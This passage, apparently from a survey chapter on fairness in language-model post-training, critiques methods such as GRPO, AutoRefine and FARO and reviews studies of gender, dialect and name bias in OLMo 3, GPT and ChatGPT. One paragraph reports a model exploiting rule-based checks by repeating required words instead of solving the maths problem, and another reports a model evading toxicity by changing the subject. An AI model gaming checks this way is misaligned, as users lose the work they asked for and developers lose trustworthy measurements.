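
GRPO was best or tied for best on every measure. But the GRPO model still scored below 33% on BBQ, which is about what random guessing would score with three answer options. The reward model's training data also included some BBQ sentences, which makes this test less independent. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all three methods lowered BBQ accuracy.

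Some of the GRPO model's low toxicity came from changing the subject. When a prompt claimed that there was a jihadist in the White House, the model replied that it had a friend who used to be in the US Army, which neither corrected the claim nor answered it. When asked to fill a gap with "he/she", it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues regard both responses as desirable, the first because it drops a harmful premise and the second because it avoids assuming a binary gender. They point out that the model's TruthfulQA scores did not fall, and conclude that it had not lost its general understanding of prompts. But TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether the model tends to change the subject in free text.

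A model can exploit a rule about words just as easily. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asked a model to solve a maths problem and include certain words in the answer. The model ignored the problem and repeated the required words over and over. Training only on checks for such rules lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. With the bonus for quality, the score was 31.6, but accuracy on IFEval was 86.1%, compared with 92.2% with the checks alone.

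### AutoRefine: rewarding the effect of a text

A reward can also depend on the effects of using the text. For AutoRefine, described in *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to rewrite job advertisements so that a recommendation system would match them with more diverse candidates. They again used the Wasserstein-1 distance, here to measure how far the gender and location of the matched candidates were from a target distribution. Unlike a single biography, a single advertisement can meet a 50% target, because it is matched with a list of candidates.

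The method first fine-tunes the model on ordinary job advertisements. It then estimates the value V of a text using reinforcement learning on existing data, and multiplies the model's probabilities by exp(βV). A typical edit replaced "maniacally focused on" with "dedicated to".

On advertisements from the technology forum Hacker News, the diversity score improved by 14%, from −23.48 to −20.17, where zero is best. Ordinary fine-tuning alone achieved about half of that improvement. On a second set of candidates, drawn from online biographies, the score improved slightly, but women fared worse. Korkmaz and colleagues calculated how often each group's relevant candidates reached the top ten, relative to the most successful group. This ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for women and rose from 0.89 to 0.97 for men.

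On data from a real hiring platform, the ratio for women rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but the diversity score that the method was supposed to improve worsened from −20.96 to −22.67. All these results come from a simulated recommendation system, so they do not show whether the new wording would change who applies for a job.

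## Fairness constraints inside the reward model: the FARO method

The weighted reward that Deng and Ji used lets good writing make up for an unfair answer, and it includes no comparison between groups. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO; Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) limits the difference between groups directly by training a reward model to predict human preferences equally well for every group, within a stated tolerance. A developer can then use that reward model to train a chatbot or to choose among its answers.

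### How skewed preferences enter a reward model

A reward model $r_\phi$ learns from pairs of answers to a prompt x in which a person preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. As in the derivation of DPO, the difference between their scores gives the probability of that preference:

$$P_\phi=\sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad L_{\text{NLL}}(\phi)=-E[\log P_\phi]$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

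Suppose group A supplied 80% of the comparisons and group B 20%, and that A always prefers a formal answer to a certain kind of question while B always prefers a casual one. A reward model without information about who is asking can assign only one probability p that the formal answer is preferred. The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, as in the example of the engineer. The model then ranks the formal answer first every time, which matches all of A's choices and none of B's.

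*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which learning rewards separately for each type of preference raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. The gap between the best and worst served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

Besides unequal numbers, Choi and colleagues mention two other sources of skew, sparse data on uncommon answers and the prejudices of the people who compare answers. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven public reward models with answers to US opinion surveys. The models differed in how well they matched public opinion overall, but they tended to favour the same groups. Their scores best matched the answers of people from the American South with less formal education.

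The usual quality tests for reward models don't reliably detect such biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, 24 of which had published scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Higher scores correlated with less racial and religious stereotyping (0.56 and 0.52), but not with less gender stereotyping (−0.37). These correlations rely on StereoSet, so they are subject to its flaws.

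### One constraint in three versions

FARO labels each preference pair with a sensitive attribute S, such as gender, that should not affect the result. It can also use an unrestricted attribute U, such as age, that is allowed to affect it. For each group i, FARO averages the probability $P_\phi$ that the reward model gives to the human-preferred answer. The three versions of FARO take this average over different sets of pairs.

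| Version | Average for group i | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $E[P_\phi\mid S=i]$ | γ |
| Equalized odds | $E[P_\phi\mid S=i,\,Y=y]$, for y = 0 and y = 1 | κ |
| Counterfactual fairness | $E[P_\phi\mid S=i,\,U=k]$, for every value k | μ |

Y is 1 if the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, and 0 if it doesn't. Writing $q_i$ for the average in the first row, demographic parity requires

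$$\max_{i,j}\,|q_i-q_j|\le\gamma$$

and the other two versions have the same form. In the example, $q_A$ is 0.8 and $q_B$ is 0.2, so the gap is 0.6.

FARO's names for its fairness constraints are misleading. Its "demographic parity" constraint requires equal accuracy, which is closer to the equalized odds of Hardt and colleagues than to equal approval rates.

FARO's equalized odds condition depends on whether the model ranked a pair correctly. It compares the model's confidence across groups, separately for correct and incorrect rankings. In the example, the model ranks all of A's pairs correctly and all of B's incorrectly, so neither comparison includes both groups, and the model passes despite the difference in accuracy. In a November 2025 draft, Choi and colleagues instead defined Y as the human preference. But $y_w$ is always the answer that people preferred, so Y would always be 1, and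 the condition would be the same as demographic parity.

The counterfactual version compares different people who share an attribute such as age. It never changes a person's group, although the definition by Kusner and colleagues requires this. The draft also calls it "conditional fairness", which fits better.

Choi and colleagues let the reward model take S as input. The model could then satisfy both A and B by scoring formal answers higher for A and casual ones higher for B. But if S were gender, a chatbot trained with this reward would answer men and women differently. Choi and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot whose advice may depend on a user's age but not their gender.

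### Probabilities instead of rankings, and one reference group

A ranking is either right or wrong, and a tiny change in the parameters almost never affects it. This leaves no gradient for training to follow, so FARO constrains the average probabilities instead.

The example disproves Choi and colleagues' claim that the gap in probabilities is an upper bound on the gap in rankings. With a tolerance of 0.02, the model can satisfy the constraint by lowering p to 0.51, so that the averages are 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B. It still ranks the formal answer first every time, so its ranking accuracy remains 100% for A and 0% for B.

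The constraint on probabilities is more useful if a developer trains a chatbot with the reward, because the size of the score difference then matters. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the original reward would multiply the odds of a formal answer by $4^{10}$, or about a million, while the constrained reward would multiply them by only about 1.5. But a system that picks the answer with the highest reward would make the same choices with either reward.

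Comparing every pair of groups takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. Three genders and three kinds of employment status make nine groups and 36 comparisons. FARO compares each group only with one reference group, which takes eight comparisons. Two groups on opposite sides of the reference group can then differ by up to the sum of their tolerances. To keep every pair of groups within 0.02 of each other, a developer can set each tolerance to 0.01.

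### How the multipliers enforce the tolerance

FARO turns the constrained problem into a Lagrangian, a single objective in which each constraint has an adjustable weight, or multiplier, $\lambda_j$:

$$\min_\phi\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\;L_{\text{NLL}}(\phi)+\sum_j\lambda_j\,c_j(\phi)$$

Here $c_j$ is the amount by which a gap exceeds its tolerance. Since either group could have the higher average, two groups need two constraints, $c_1=q_A-q_B-\gamma$ and $c_2=q_B-q_A-\gamma$. The algorithm alternates between the model and the multipliers:

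1. It sets every multiplier to 0.
2. It trains the reward model on the combined objective, with the multipliers fixed, until the objective nearly stops changing.
3. It measures each $c_j$ and updates the multiplier, keeping it between 0 and a cap R:

$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\min\bigl(R,\;\max(0,\;\lambda_j+\eta\,c_j)\bigr)$$

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then averages the parameters of the T models.

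In the example, the first round produces the ordinary reward model with p = 0.8. With γ = 0.02, $c_1$ is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.58. A step size η of 0.5 raises the first multiplier from 0 to 0.29. The opposite constraint has $c_2$ = −0.62, so its multiplier stays at 0. The table shows the results if each later round uses the best p for the current multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier during training | p | Gap | $c_1$ | Updated multiplier |
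|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.672 | 0.344 | 0.324 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.580 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.522 |
| Limit | 0.580 | 0.510 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.580 |

The developer chooses the tolerance, and the algorithm finds the weight that achieves it. With a fixed fairness penalty, the developer would have to find the weight of 0.58 by trial and error. However, the algorithm can't meet the tolerance if the cap R is lower than the weight required. If R were 0.3, the gap would stay at 0.33 however long training continued.

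In this example, fairness comes entirely from making the model less certain. Its preference loss rises from 0.500 to 0.681, almost the 0.693 of a coin toss, and it still can't predict B's choices. With real data, the model may learn features that help it predict them, which would close the gap in a better way. Both solutions satisfy the constraint equally well, so only the preference loss steers training towards the better one.

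Choi and colleagues also give versions of FARO for DPO and GRPO. The DPO version replaces the reward with β log(π/π_ref), as in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, so the constraint applies directly to the chatbot's probabilities. Choi and colleagues report no experiments with either version.

### The guarantee for the reward model

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model exceeds its tolerance by no more than

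$$\rho+k_1\,R/\sqrt{T}+k_2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$$

The first term, ρ, is the error from stopping each round of training early. The second shrinks with more rounds, and the third with more data on the smallest group, which has n preference pairs. Halving the second term takes about four times as many rounds, and halving the third takes about four times as much data on that group. The theorem doesn't specify the factors $k_1$ and $k_2$, so a developer can't calculate a limit for a particular model from the formula.

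The proof also assumes that the group averages are convex functions of the model's parameters. Roughly, this means that averaging the parameters of several models can't produce one that violates the constraint more than those models do on average. Neural networks do not have this property. The algorithm restarts from random parameters in every round, and averaging the parameters of separately trained networks often produces one that works badly. The November draft offers the more practical alternative of keeping the model that does best on validation data, but the convexity argument does not cover that choice.

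The last step of the proof relies on the claim that the gap in probabilities is at least as large as the gap in rankings, which is false in the example. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect the method to work in simple settings, but it does not guarantee that a real language model is fair.

### From a fair reward to a fair chatbot

A second result limits how much fairness can deteriorate when a developer trains a chatbot $\pi_\beta$ from an original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

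$$\Delta(\pi_\beta)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Δ is the largest difference between groups, for example in how often they get a helpful answer. It can't exceed 1, so the bound no longer constrains it once the KL divergence reaches 0.5 nats, where the square root in the bound equals 1. Balancing GPT-2's biographies would have required a divergence of 0.65 nats. Even choosing the best of ten sampled answers, as Choi and colleagues do in one test, can produce a divergence of up to 1.4 nats.

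Smaller changes can break the bound if the KL divergence is averaged over all prompts, as it is in the draft. Suppose two groups both get a helpful answer 50% of the time, and one of them sends only 10% of the prompts. Training could raise that group's rate of helpful answers to 80% with a KL divergence of 0.19 nats on its own prompts, which is only 0.019 nats when averaged over all prompts. The formula then gives a maximum gap of 20 percentage points, but the real gap is 30.

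The most important theorem, on transfer, states that a chatbot trained with the fair reward is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward, apart from the small error in the first theorem. The proof starts from the fact that a larger difference in reward produces a larger difference in the chatbot's probabilities, and concludes that a reward with smaller gaps between groups must produce a chatbot with smaller gaps. In the draft, the theorem held only "under standard monotonicity assumptions". The February 2026 version drops those words from the theorem, but the proof still depends on the assumption.

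The assumption can fail because the original chatbot may already treat groups differently. In the example below, β is 1, and the preference probability is the reward model's probability that the helpful answer is preferred to an unhelpful one.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers from the original chatbot | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Ordinary reward: preference probability | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
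| Helpful answers after training with it | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| Fair reward: preference probability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Helpful answers after training with it | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The ordinary reward multiplies the odds of a helpful answer by 2 for group 1 and by 8 for group 2, which happens to cancel the original difference. The fair reward multiplies both by 4 and leaves the gap at 30 points. Real rewards will rarely cancel a gap this exactly, and a fair reward may well help in most cases, but the theorem doesn't prove that it always does.

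Choi and colleagues also prove that varying the tolerances and β produces some models for which no other setting gives both lower error and less unfairness. This doesn't mean that any of these models makes a good trade-off between the two.

### Fairness to raters and fairness to the people described

A reward model can predict different groups' preferences equally well and still reward stereotypes. If 90% of men and 90% of women prefer the answer that calls a nurse "she", a model that learns this preference is equally accurate for both groups.

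The mismatch matters for FARO's experiments because Choi and colleagues trained their reward models on PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbot answers. As Elle describes it, PRISM's demographic labels refer to the people giving the feedback. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the constraint would make the reward model predict men's and women's preferences equally well. But the stereotypes in BBQ are about the people described in its questions. Choi and colleagues don't explain why the constraint should improve BBQ results or specify which PRISM attributes or tolerances they used.

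Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that raters are served equally well either. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied simulated robots that had to learn how different users preferred them to move. Some users' reward models were much harder to optimise than others', and the standard methods served those users poorly. The paper cites earlier work showing that a reward can rank every pair correctly and still give too weak a signal for training. The tests were of robot control, but the problem could also arise with text.

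### Results on employment data

Choi and colleagues first tested FARO on ACSEmployment, a US survey dataset for predicting whether a person has a job. The standard classifier in the table had no fairness constraint, and the adjusted one had its decision thresholds changed after training.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 87.7% | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.062 |
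| Adjusted classifier | 87.9% | 0.026 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| FARO, demographic parity | 88.9% | 0.007 | 0.111 | 0.047 |
| FARO, equalized odds | 88.4% | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| FARO, counterfactual | 88.4% | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.042 |

Each version had the smallest gap on its own measure, with no loss of accuracy. But the demographic parity version left the odds gap almost unchanged. The first theorem, as written, limits all three gaps, although training constrains only one. The odds gaps varied widely, with a margin of ±0.132 for the standard classifier, so the improvement from 0.112 to 0.073 is uncertain.

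### Results on BBQ and HolisticBias

The language experiments used three small models from 2024, with roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. For BBQ, the reward model scored the answer options and the highest-scoring one was selected. For HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many identities, each language model wrote ten answers to a prompt, the reward model chose one, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity. The last column shows the average toxicity of the chosen answers divided by that of answers sampled directly, so lower is better.

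| Model and constraint | Ambiguous accuracy | Disambiguated accuracy | Ambiguous bias | Disambiguated bias | Toxicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, original | 63.91% | 83.20% | 14.73 | −0.81 | 0.712 |
| Demographic parity | 63.20% | 83.93% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 0.462 |
| Equalized odds | 63.72% | 82.71% | 12.96 | −0.82 | 0.193 |
| Counterfactual | 62.86% | 83.10% | 10.55 | −0.97 | 0.356 |
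| Phi-3-Mini, original | 42.14% | 71.92% | 11.91 | 1.42 | 1.007 |
| Demographic parity | 46.55% | 71.99% | 9.15 | 1.01 | 0.947 |
| Equalized odds | 44.01% | 70.05% | 10.86 | 1.04 | 0.925 |
| Counterfactual | 45.92% | 71.73% | 9.01 | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, original | 58.97% | 74.14% | 11.44 | −0.09 | 0.945 |
| Demographic parity | 59.18% | 75.11% | 9.11 | −0.10 | 0.906 |
| Equalized odds | 57.66% | 74.06% | 10.87 | −0.10 | 0.911 |
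| Counterfactual | 58.91% | 73.12% | 8.04 | −0.16 | 0.935 |

Every version lowered the ambiguous bias score. Gemma's score fell the most, from 14.73 to 6.81 with demographic parity, while accuracy hardly changed. Its disambiguated bias moved slightly further from zero, from −0.81 to −1.01 on a scale from −100 to 100.

The reported accuracy suggests that Gemma didn't lower its bias score just by answering "unknown" more often. By the BBQ formula, the stereotyped share of its answers that named a person fell from about 70% to 59%. For Phi-3-Mini, that share fell only from about 60% to 59%, and part of the improvement in its bias score came from more "unknown" answers.

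Equalized odds reduced BBQ bias the least in all three models, but it produced by far the lowest toxicity ratio for Gemma, 0.193. A lower average doesn't show that answers about different groups became equally toxic.

### Problems with the baselines

Gemma's baseline is doubtful. Choi and colleagues took it from previously reported scores, but Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists their figure of 83.20% as the model's accuracy on *ambiguous* questions and gives 69.31% for disambiguated ones. The report has no BBQ bias scores, so 14.73 must come from somewhere else.

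Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 83.2% to 63.2% if Choi and colleagues mislabelled only the baseline, but stayed at about 83% if they swapped the two columns throughout. The claim that accuracy was almost unchanged depends on which mistake they made.

The testing method also changed along with the model. Google gave Gemma four worked examples before each question, whereas FARO compared the reward scores of the answer options. BBQ scores are sensitive to such differences. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested the larger Gemma 2 9B with 22 combinations of prompt wording. On a scale from −1 to 1, its bias score on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.056 to 0.096 for religion and from 0.106 to 0.278 for age. FARO's best result for the smaller Gemma was a reduction by a factor of 2.2, which is within the range that wording alone can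 produce. Choi and colleagues tested the original Phi-3-Mini and Qwen models themselves, so those comparisons don't rely on borrowed scores, but the improvements are smaller.

The BBQ results lack the most useful comparison, a reward model trained on the same PRISM data without a constraint. Training on human feedback alone might have lowered the bias. The original models' toxicity ratios may come from such an unconstrained reward model, because something must have chosen among their ten answers, but Choi and colleagues don't say what did.

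The FARO paper reports how much training reduced each fairness gap on PRISM, but not the size of the gap that remained. For Gemma with demographic parity, the reduction was 0.55. Without the remaining gap and the tolerance, readers cannot tell whether the model satisfied its constraint.

These tests don't show whether fairness transfers from the reward model to a chatbot, because the reward model only scored or selected answers. In a separate experiment with Gemma, Choi and colleagues varied β and found good trade-offs between bias and accuracy at values from 0.03 to 0.1. They call the results in this range robust, but the draft reported some sensitivity to β, for instance at 0.05.

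### Other constrained methods from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of FARO by early December 2026, but related work suggests some ways to improve it. One concern is that a multiplier rises only after the model has violated its constraint. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compared a similar scheme with a method designed to stay within its constraint throughout fine-tuning. That constraint limited harmful output, not fairness. Both methods preserved performance about equally well. The multiplier scheme needed less computation but left more harm on two of the three tasks.

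Group averages can also hide bad results on individual pairs. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also uses a Lagrangian, but gives each training example its own constraint and multiplier. A fairness version could require the reward model to score each answer and its gender-swapped copy nearly the same. Like BBQ, this constraint would concern the people in the text, but it would have the problems of automatic word swapping.

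A reward model can also score fairness directly. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained one to score a language model's reasoning before decisions such as whether to grant bail or a loan. The system samples several lines of reasoning and gives less weight to those that score as biased. This method avoids the gap between fairness to raters and fairness to the people described, but it sets no limit on the disparity between groups, and the result depends on how well the reward model detects bias.

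## Stereotypes in chatbots after standard post-training

Developers usually train chatbots towards broad aims, such as helpful and harmless answers, rather than towards a stated share or tolerance. This training still changes how a model writes about social groups. Researchers can trace this change in OLMo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI published the model's training data and a checkpoint from every stage.

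### OLMo 3 before and after post-training

Gadhia and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 as a base model, after SFT, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They asked for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. Half of the 19,200 narratives came from prompts that stated the worker's gender. The other prompts listed gender among the details for the model to fill in. A second language model labelled the workers in this second half as male, female or neither. Its labels were correct for 90.5% of narratives in which the researchers had set the worker's gender.

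The odds of a female worker are the number of women divided by the number of men. An odds ratio of 2 means that post-training doubled these odds. The last two columns of the table convert the ratios into percentages for two imaginary occupations.

| Stage | Odds ratio compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the base model wrote 50% | Women, if the base model wrote 10% |
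|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% | 26% |

The estimate rises at every stage, but only the first increase is clear. The intervals overlap widely, and the final model's odds are just 1.36 times those of the SFT model.

The first step is also the hardest to interpret because the prompts changed at the same point. The base model continued a text that began "I am thinking of someone", while the later versions followed an instruction to write a narrative. Thaler and colleagues had the same problem with OLMo 7B. Comparing the three tuned versions with each other avoids this problem, but the differences between them are small.

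OLMo 3 leaned towards women even before post-training. For nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, the base model's share of women was higher than in US labour statistics. OLMo 7B's base model, by contrast, wrote mostly about men. The prompt may explain part of OLMo 3's lean, since it explicitly invites the model to invent a gender. The 15 occupations in the main test probably exaggerate the lean somewhat, because the researchers deliberately included male-dominated jobs that the base model tended to give to women.

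Occupation affected how often the model wrote about women far more than post-training did. The odds that it wrote about a woman were more than 1,000 times as high for secretaries as for carpenters, whereas post-training as a whole multiplied the odds by about three. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the final model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest. It was still least likely to write about women in those male-dominated jobs.

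The separate results for each occupation show that the stereotypes persisted. The regression behind these figures can't show this by itself, because it applies one multiplier to every occupation. Women's overall share rose while the occupational stereotypes stayed, as in the ideal solution to the biography constraint, but OLMo 3's post-training had no stated target for gender.

### More women, but less varied stories

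When the prompt stated the gender, Gadhia and colleagues could compare how the model wrote about men and women in the same job. They converted each narrative into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used the average distance between these lists to measure how much the narratives varied in content.

The base model's narratives about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than its narratives about men. Post-training increased the variety of narratives about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For women, the increase was 0.27 after SFT and close to zero after the later stages. Together, these figures imply that the tuned models' narratives about women were roughly half a standard deviation less varied than those about men.

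This reversal did not appear when the model chose the gender itself. A developer who tested only prompts without a stated gender would therefore see more women but miss the greater uniformity of stories in which the user had asked for a woman.

The researchers also measured regard for the worker, which fell after post-training for both genders, but somewhat less for women. Gender was again a minor factor. The gap between men and women in the base model was 0.20 standard deviations, while the gap between teachers, portrayed most favourably, and mechanics, portrayed least favourably, was 2.15. A university education raised regard by 0.54. A test limited to gender would miss these larger differences by occupation and education.

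### What the SFT data does and doesn't explain

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the source of the shift in the SFT dataset, which contains about 2.1 million prompts and responses. They counted 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7%, but most mentions of occupations referred to men. They conclude that neither finding can explain why the odds of a female worker more than doubled.

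However, their check on occupations used a classifier that assigned a gender to each mention by reading only the user's side of the exchange, whereas SFT often trains a model only on the responses. If users wrote about engineers as men and the responses invented female engineers, the check would show a skew toward men when the responses skewed toward women. The overall word count doesn't resolve this either, because a small surplus across all topics could hide a large one in stories about workers.

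The rise after SFT can't come from rejected answers, which Thaler and colleagues proposed as the explanation for OLMo 7B, because SFT uses none. Another possibility is that other chatbots generated some of the SFT responses and OLMo 3 learned their patterns. Researchers could test these ideas by balancing the genders in the responses and repeating SFT from the same base model, much as Nadkarni and colleagues did with pronouns in pretraining.

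### One-sided effects in GPT models

Training against one bias can produce another in the opposite direction, an effect often called over-correction. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, looked for it in three OpenAI models. They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of schoolchildren, complete with spelling mistakes. In 17 pairs, one sentence fitted a stereotype about girls and the other a stereotype about boys. The remaining three pairs stated the gender. They asked each model, ten times per sentence, to imagine the writer's name, age and gender.

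A girl counts as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5. The score is the average distance between the model's answer and the stereotypical one, so 0 means the model always followed the stereotype and 1 means it always did the opposite.

| Model | Sentences associated with girls | Sentences associated with boys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

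The models almost never attributed loving ballet or wanting to be a nurse to a boy, but they often attributed playing football to a girl. GPT-3.5 made the future firefighter a girl all ten times and GPT-4o never did. The effect was weaker in the newer models, at least on this sentence and on average.

A general preference for girls would produce the same asymmetry. A model that answered "girl" every time would score 0 on the first set and 1 on the second, without treating girls who break stereotypes any differently from boys who do. None of the three models always answered "girl", since all of them identified the child with new swimming trunks as a boy every time. Still, the score can't distinguish a general preference for girls from a specific tendency to put girls in traditionally male roles.

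Some sentences are also poor tests. One sentence classed as masculine is about a child who wants long hair against their mother's wishes. GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.9, meaning it almost always chose a girl. This counted as defying the stereotype, although wanting long hair is, if anything, stereotypically feminine. Five of the 20 sentences, including this one, account for 80% of GPT-4o's score for boys.

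In a second set of experiments, Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether certain acts were acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. Harassing a woman scored 1 in all 50 trials. Harassing a man averaged 3.34 and sacrificing a person's life averaged 3.61, so GPT-4 rated harassing a woman as less acceptable than sacrificing a life. The gap between women and men was also large for abuse, but almost absent for torture. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations, the gap disappeared.

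Fulgu and Capraro think fine-tuning caused these effects. They argue that models with only pretraining usually err towards excluding people, and that abuse and harassment are more central than torture to public debate about gender. They also point to the models' own explanations. In nine of ten trials, GPT-3.5 gave a female name to a child who had drawn himself as a boy, and in five of those nine its explanation mentioned diversity.

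This evidence doesn't show whether the pattern comes from fine-tuning or pretraining. Web text reflects the same public debate and probably condemns the harassment of women far more often than the harassment of men, so pretraining alone might produce the same pattern. A model's explanation of its answer also doesn't show how its developers trained it. OLMo 3's lean towards women grew during post-training, which partly supports a role for fine-tuning, but its base model already leaned that way. OpenAI didn't publish the base versions of the chatbots in this study, so the researchers couldn't make the same comparison.

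### Changing the user's name in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examines first-person fairness, meaning how bias affects the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research dealt with decisions about other people, such as which applicant to interview. Users' names are a natural way to test first-person fairness because they often suggest a gender or an ethnic background. People give their names when they ask for help with an email, for example, and ChatGPT's memory feature can carry them into later conversations.

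The researchers kept the request the same, changed the user's name and compared the answers. They looked for differences that reflected a harmful stereotype rather than treating every difference as a failure, because OpenAI wants ChatGPT to adapt to users' preferences. They found several subtle but systematic differences between groups.

This is close to the counterfactual tests with names in a prompt, except that the name belongs to the user rather than to someone in the text. It covers ordinary requests, which benchmarks rarely resemble, but any average over them depends heavily on what people ask. Suppose 95% of requests, such as converting miles to kilometres, leave no room for a stereotype, and 2% of the answers to the rest contain one. The overall rate is then only 0.1%, although a user who often asks for stories or career advice would meet stereotypes much more often. At this rate,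 a service that answered a billion requests would produce a million stereotyped answers.

A name test shows nothing about users who never give their name but reveal their background in other ways, such as through their dialect.

### What a near-perfect BBQ score leaves out

Developers also report results on standard benchmarks. Anthropic reports a score of 99.7% on BBQ for Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, *StereoTales*, 2026).

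If the figure refers to the ambiguous questions, BBQ can hardly measure any further change, because the bias score would be only 0.3% even if every remaining error followed a stereotype. Marcuzzi and colleagues found with other models that a strong preference can reappear when the option to answer "unknown" is missing.

Other results from developers are harder to compare. OpenAI, for instance, reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias, but this was an internal test without outside review, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. All the prompts were in American English and about US issues, and the test did not measure bias towards social groups.

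### Implicit associations

A direct question about a stereotype gives a chatbot a clear cue to reject it, so researchers also use indirect tests based on psychological tests of implicit bias in people. In a typical test, the model matches words with groups, which can reveal a stereotype without requiring the model to agree with it. Fulgu and Capraro describe earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to pair physics and engineering with "boy", and English and philosophy with "girl".

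Alignment training, the part of post-training that aims at harmless behaviour, may even strengthen such associations. There is some evidence that aligned models represent race less clearly in their early layers when a text is ambiguous, so whatever they learned about avoiding racial bias doesn't take effect. Making a model represent race more strongly reduces the bias. This is the reverse of the embedding penalty and INLP, which try to remove information about the group. If this explanation is right, removing that information could also remove the signal a model needs to avoid bias.

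Newer chatbots often write out reasoning steps before they answer. In people, quick associations tend to reflect patterns in their surroundings, while deliberate answers are closer to the views they consciously hold. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. Turning reasoning on reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, but the effect varied with the type of model and the kind of bias. Reasoning also affected word-matching tasks about social groups differently from similar tasks unrelated to people.

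The 91% figure is a maximum. Reasoning made little difference in tests of medical bias, and it fell far short of removing the bias when a question hinted at a person's group without naming it. A model that reasons also has more opportunity to recognise a word-matching task as a test of bias, so it may give a balanced answer there and still write the usual stereotypes into a story, where nothing draws attention to them.

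### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect is an especially important indirect cue because users reveal it in everything they write. Gadhia and colleagues cite *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) among the work suggesting that post-training changes how bias appears without removing the underlying associations.

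Earlier comparisons of African American and Standard American English did not establish whether a model that judges African American English more harshly does so because it associates the dialect with Black speakers or because the dialect has less prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to help separate race from prestige, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Most speakers of both are Black, but Nigerian Standard English has higher status.

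The researchers adapted the matched guise technique, a method from the 1960s in which people rate recordings of one speaker using different accents. They prepared 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. They measured how strongly ten open-weight models associated each version with words such as "reliable" or "shady" when judging the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

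Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the meaning is the same. This is a strong design, but it depends on the quality of the translations, since a small change in tone could also affect whether someone sounds reliable. The study produced more than half a million scores, but they are not all independent evidence because they come from the same 260 groups of sentences. Combining these groups with four varieties, three situations and ten models gives about 31,000 combinations, with at least 16 scores each on average.

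Landlords don't usually choose tenants by asking a model for adjectives, so the scores don't measure the size of any effect on real decisions. But a system that screens written applications would receive the same cues, even if the names were removed.

### Stories with almost no female animals

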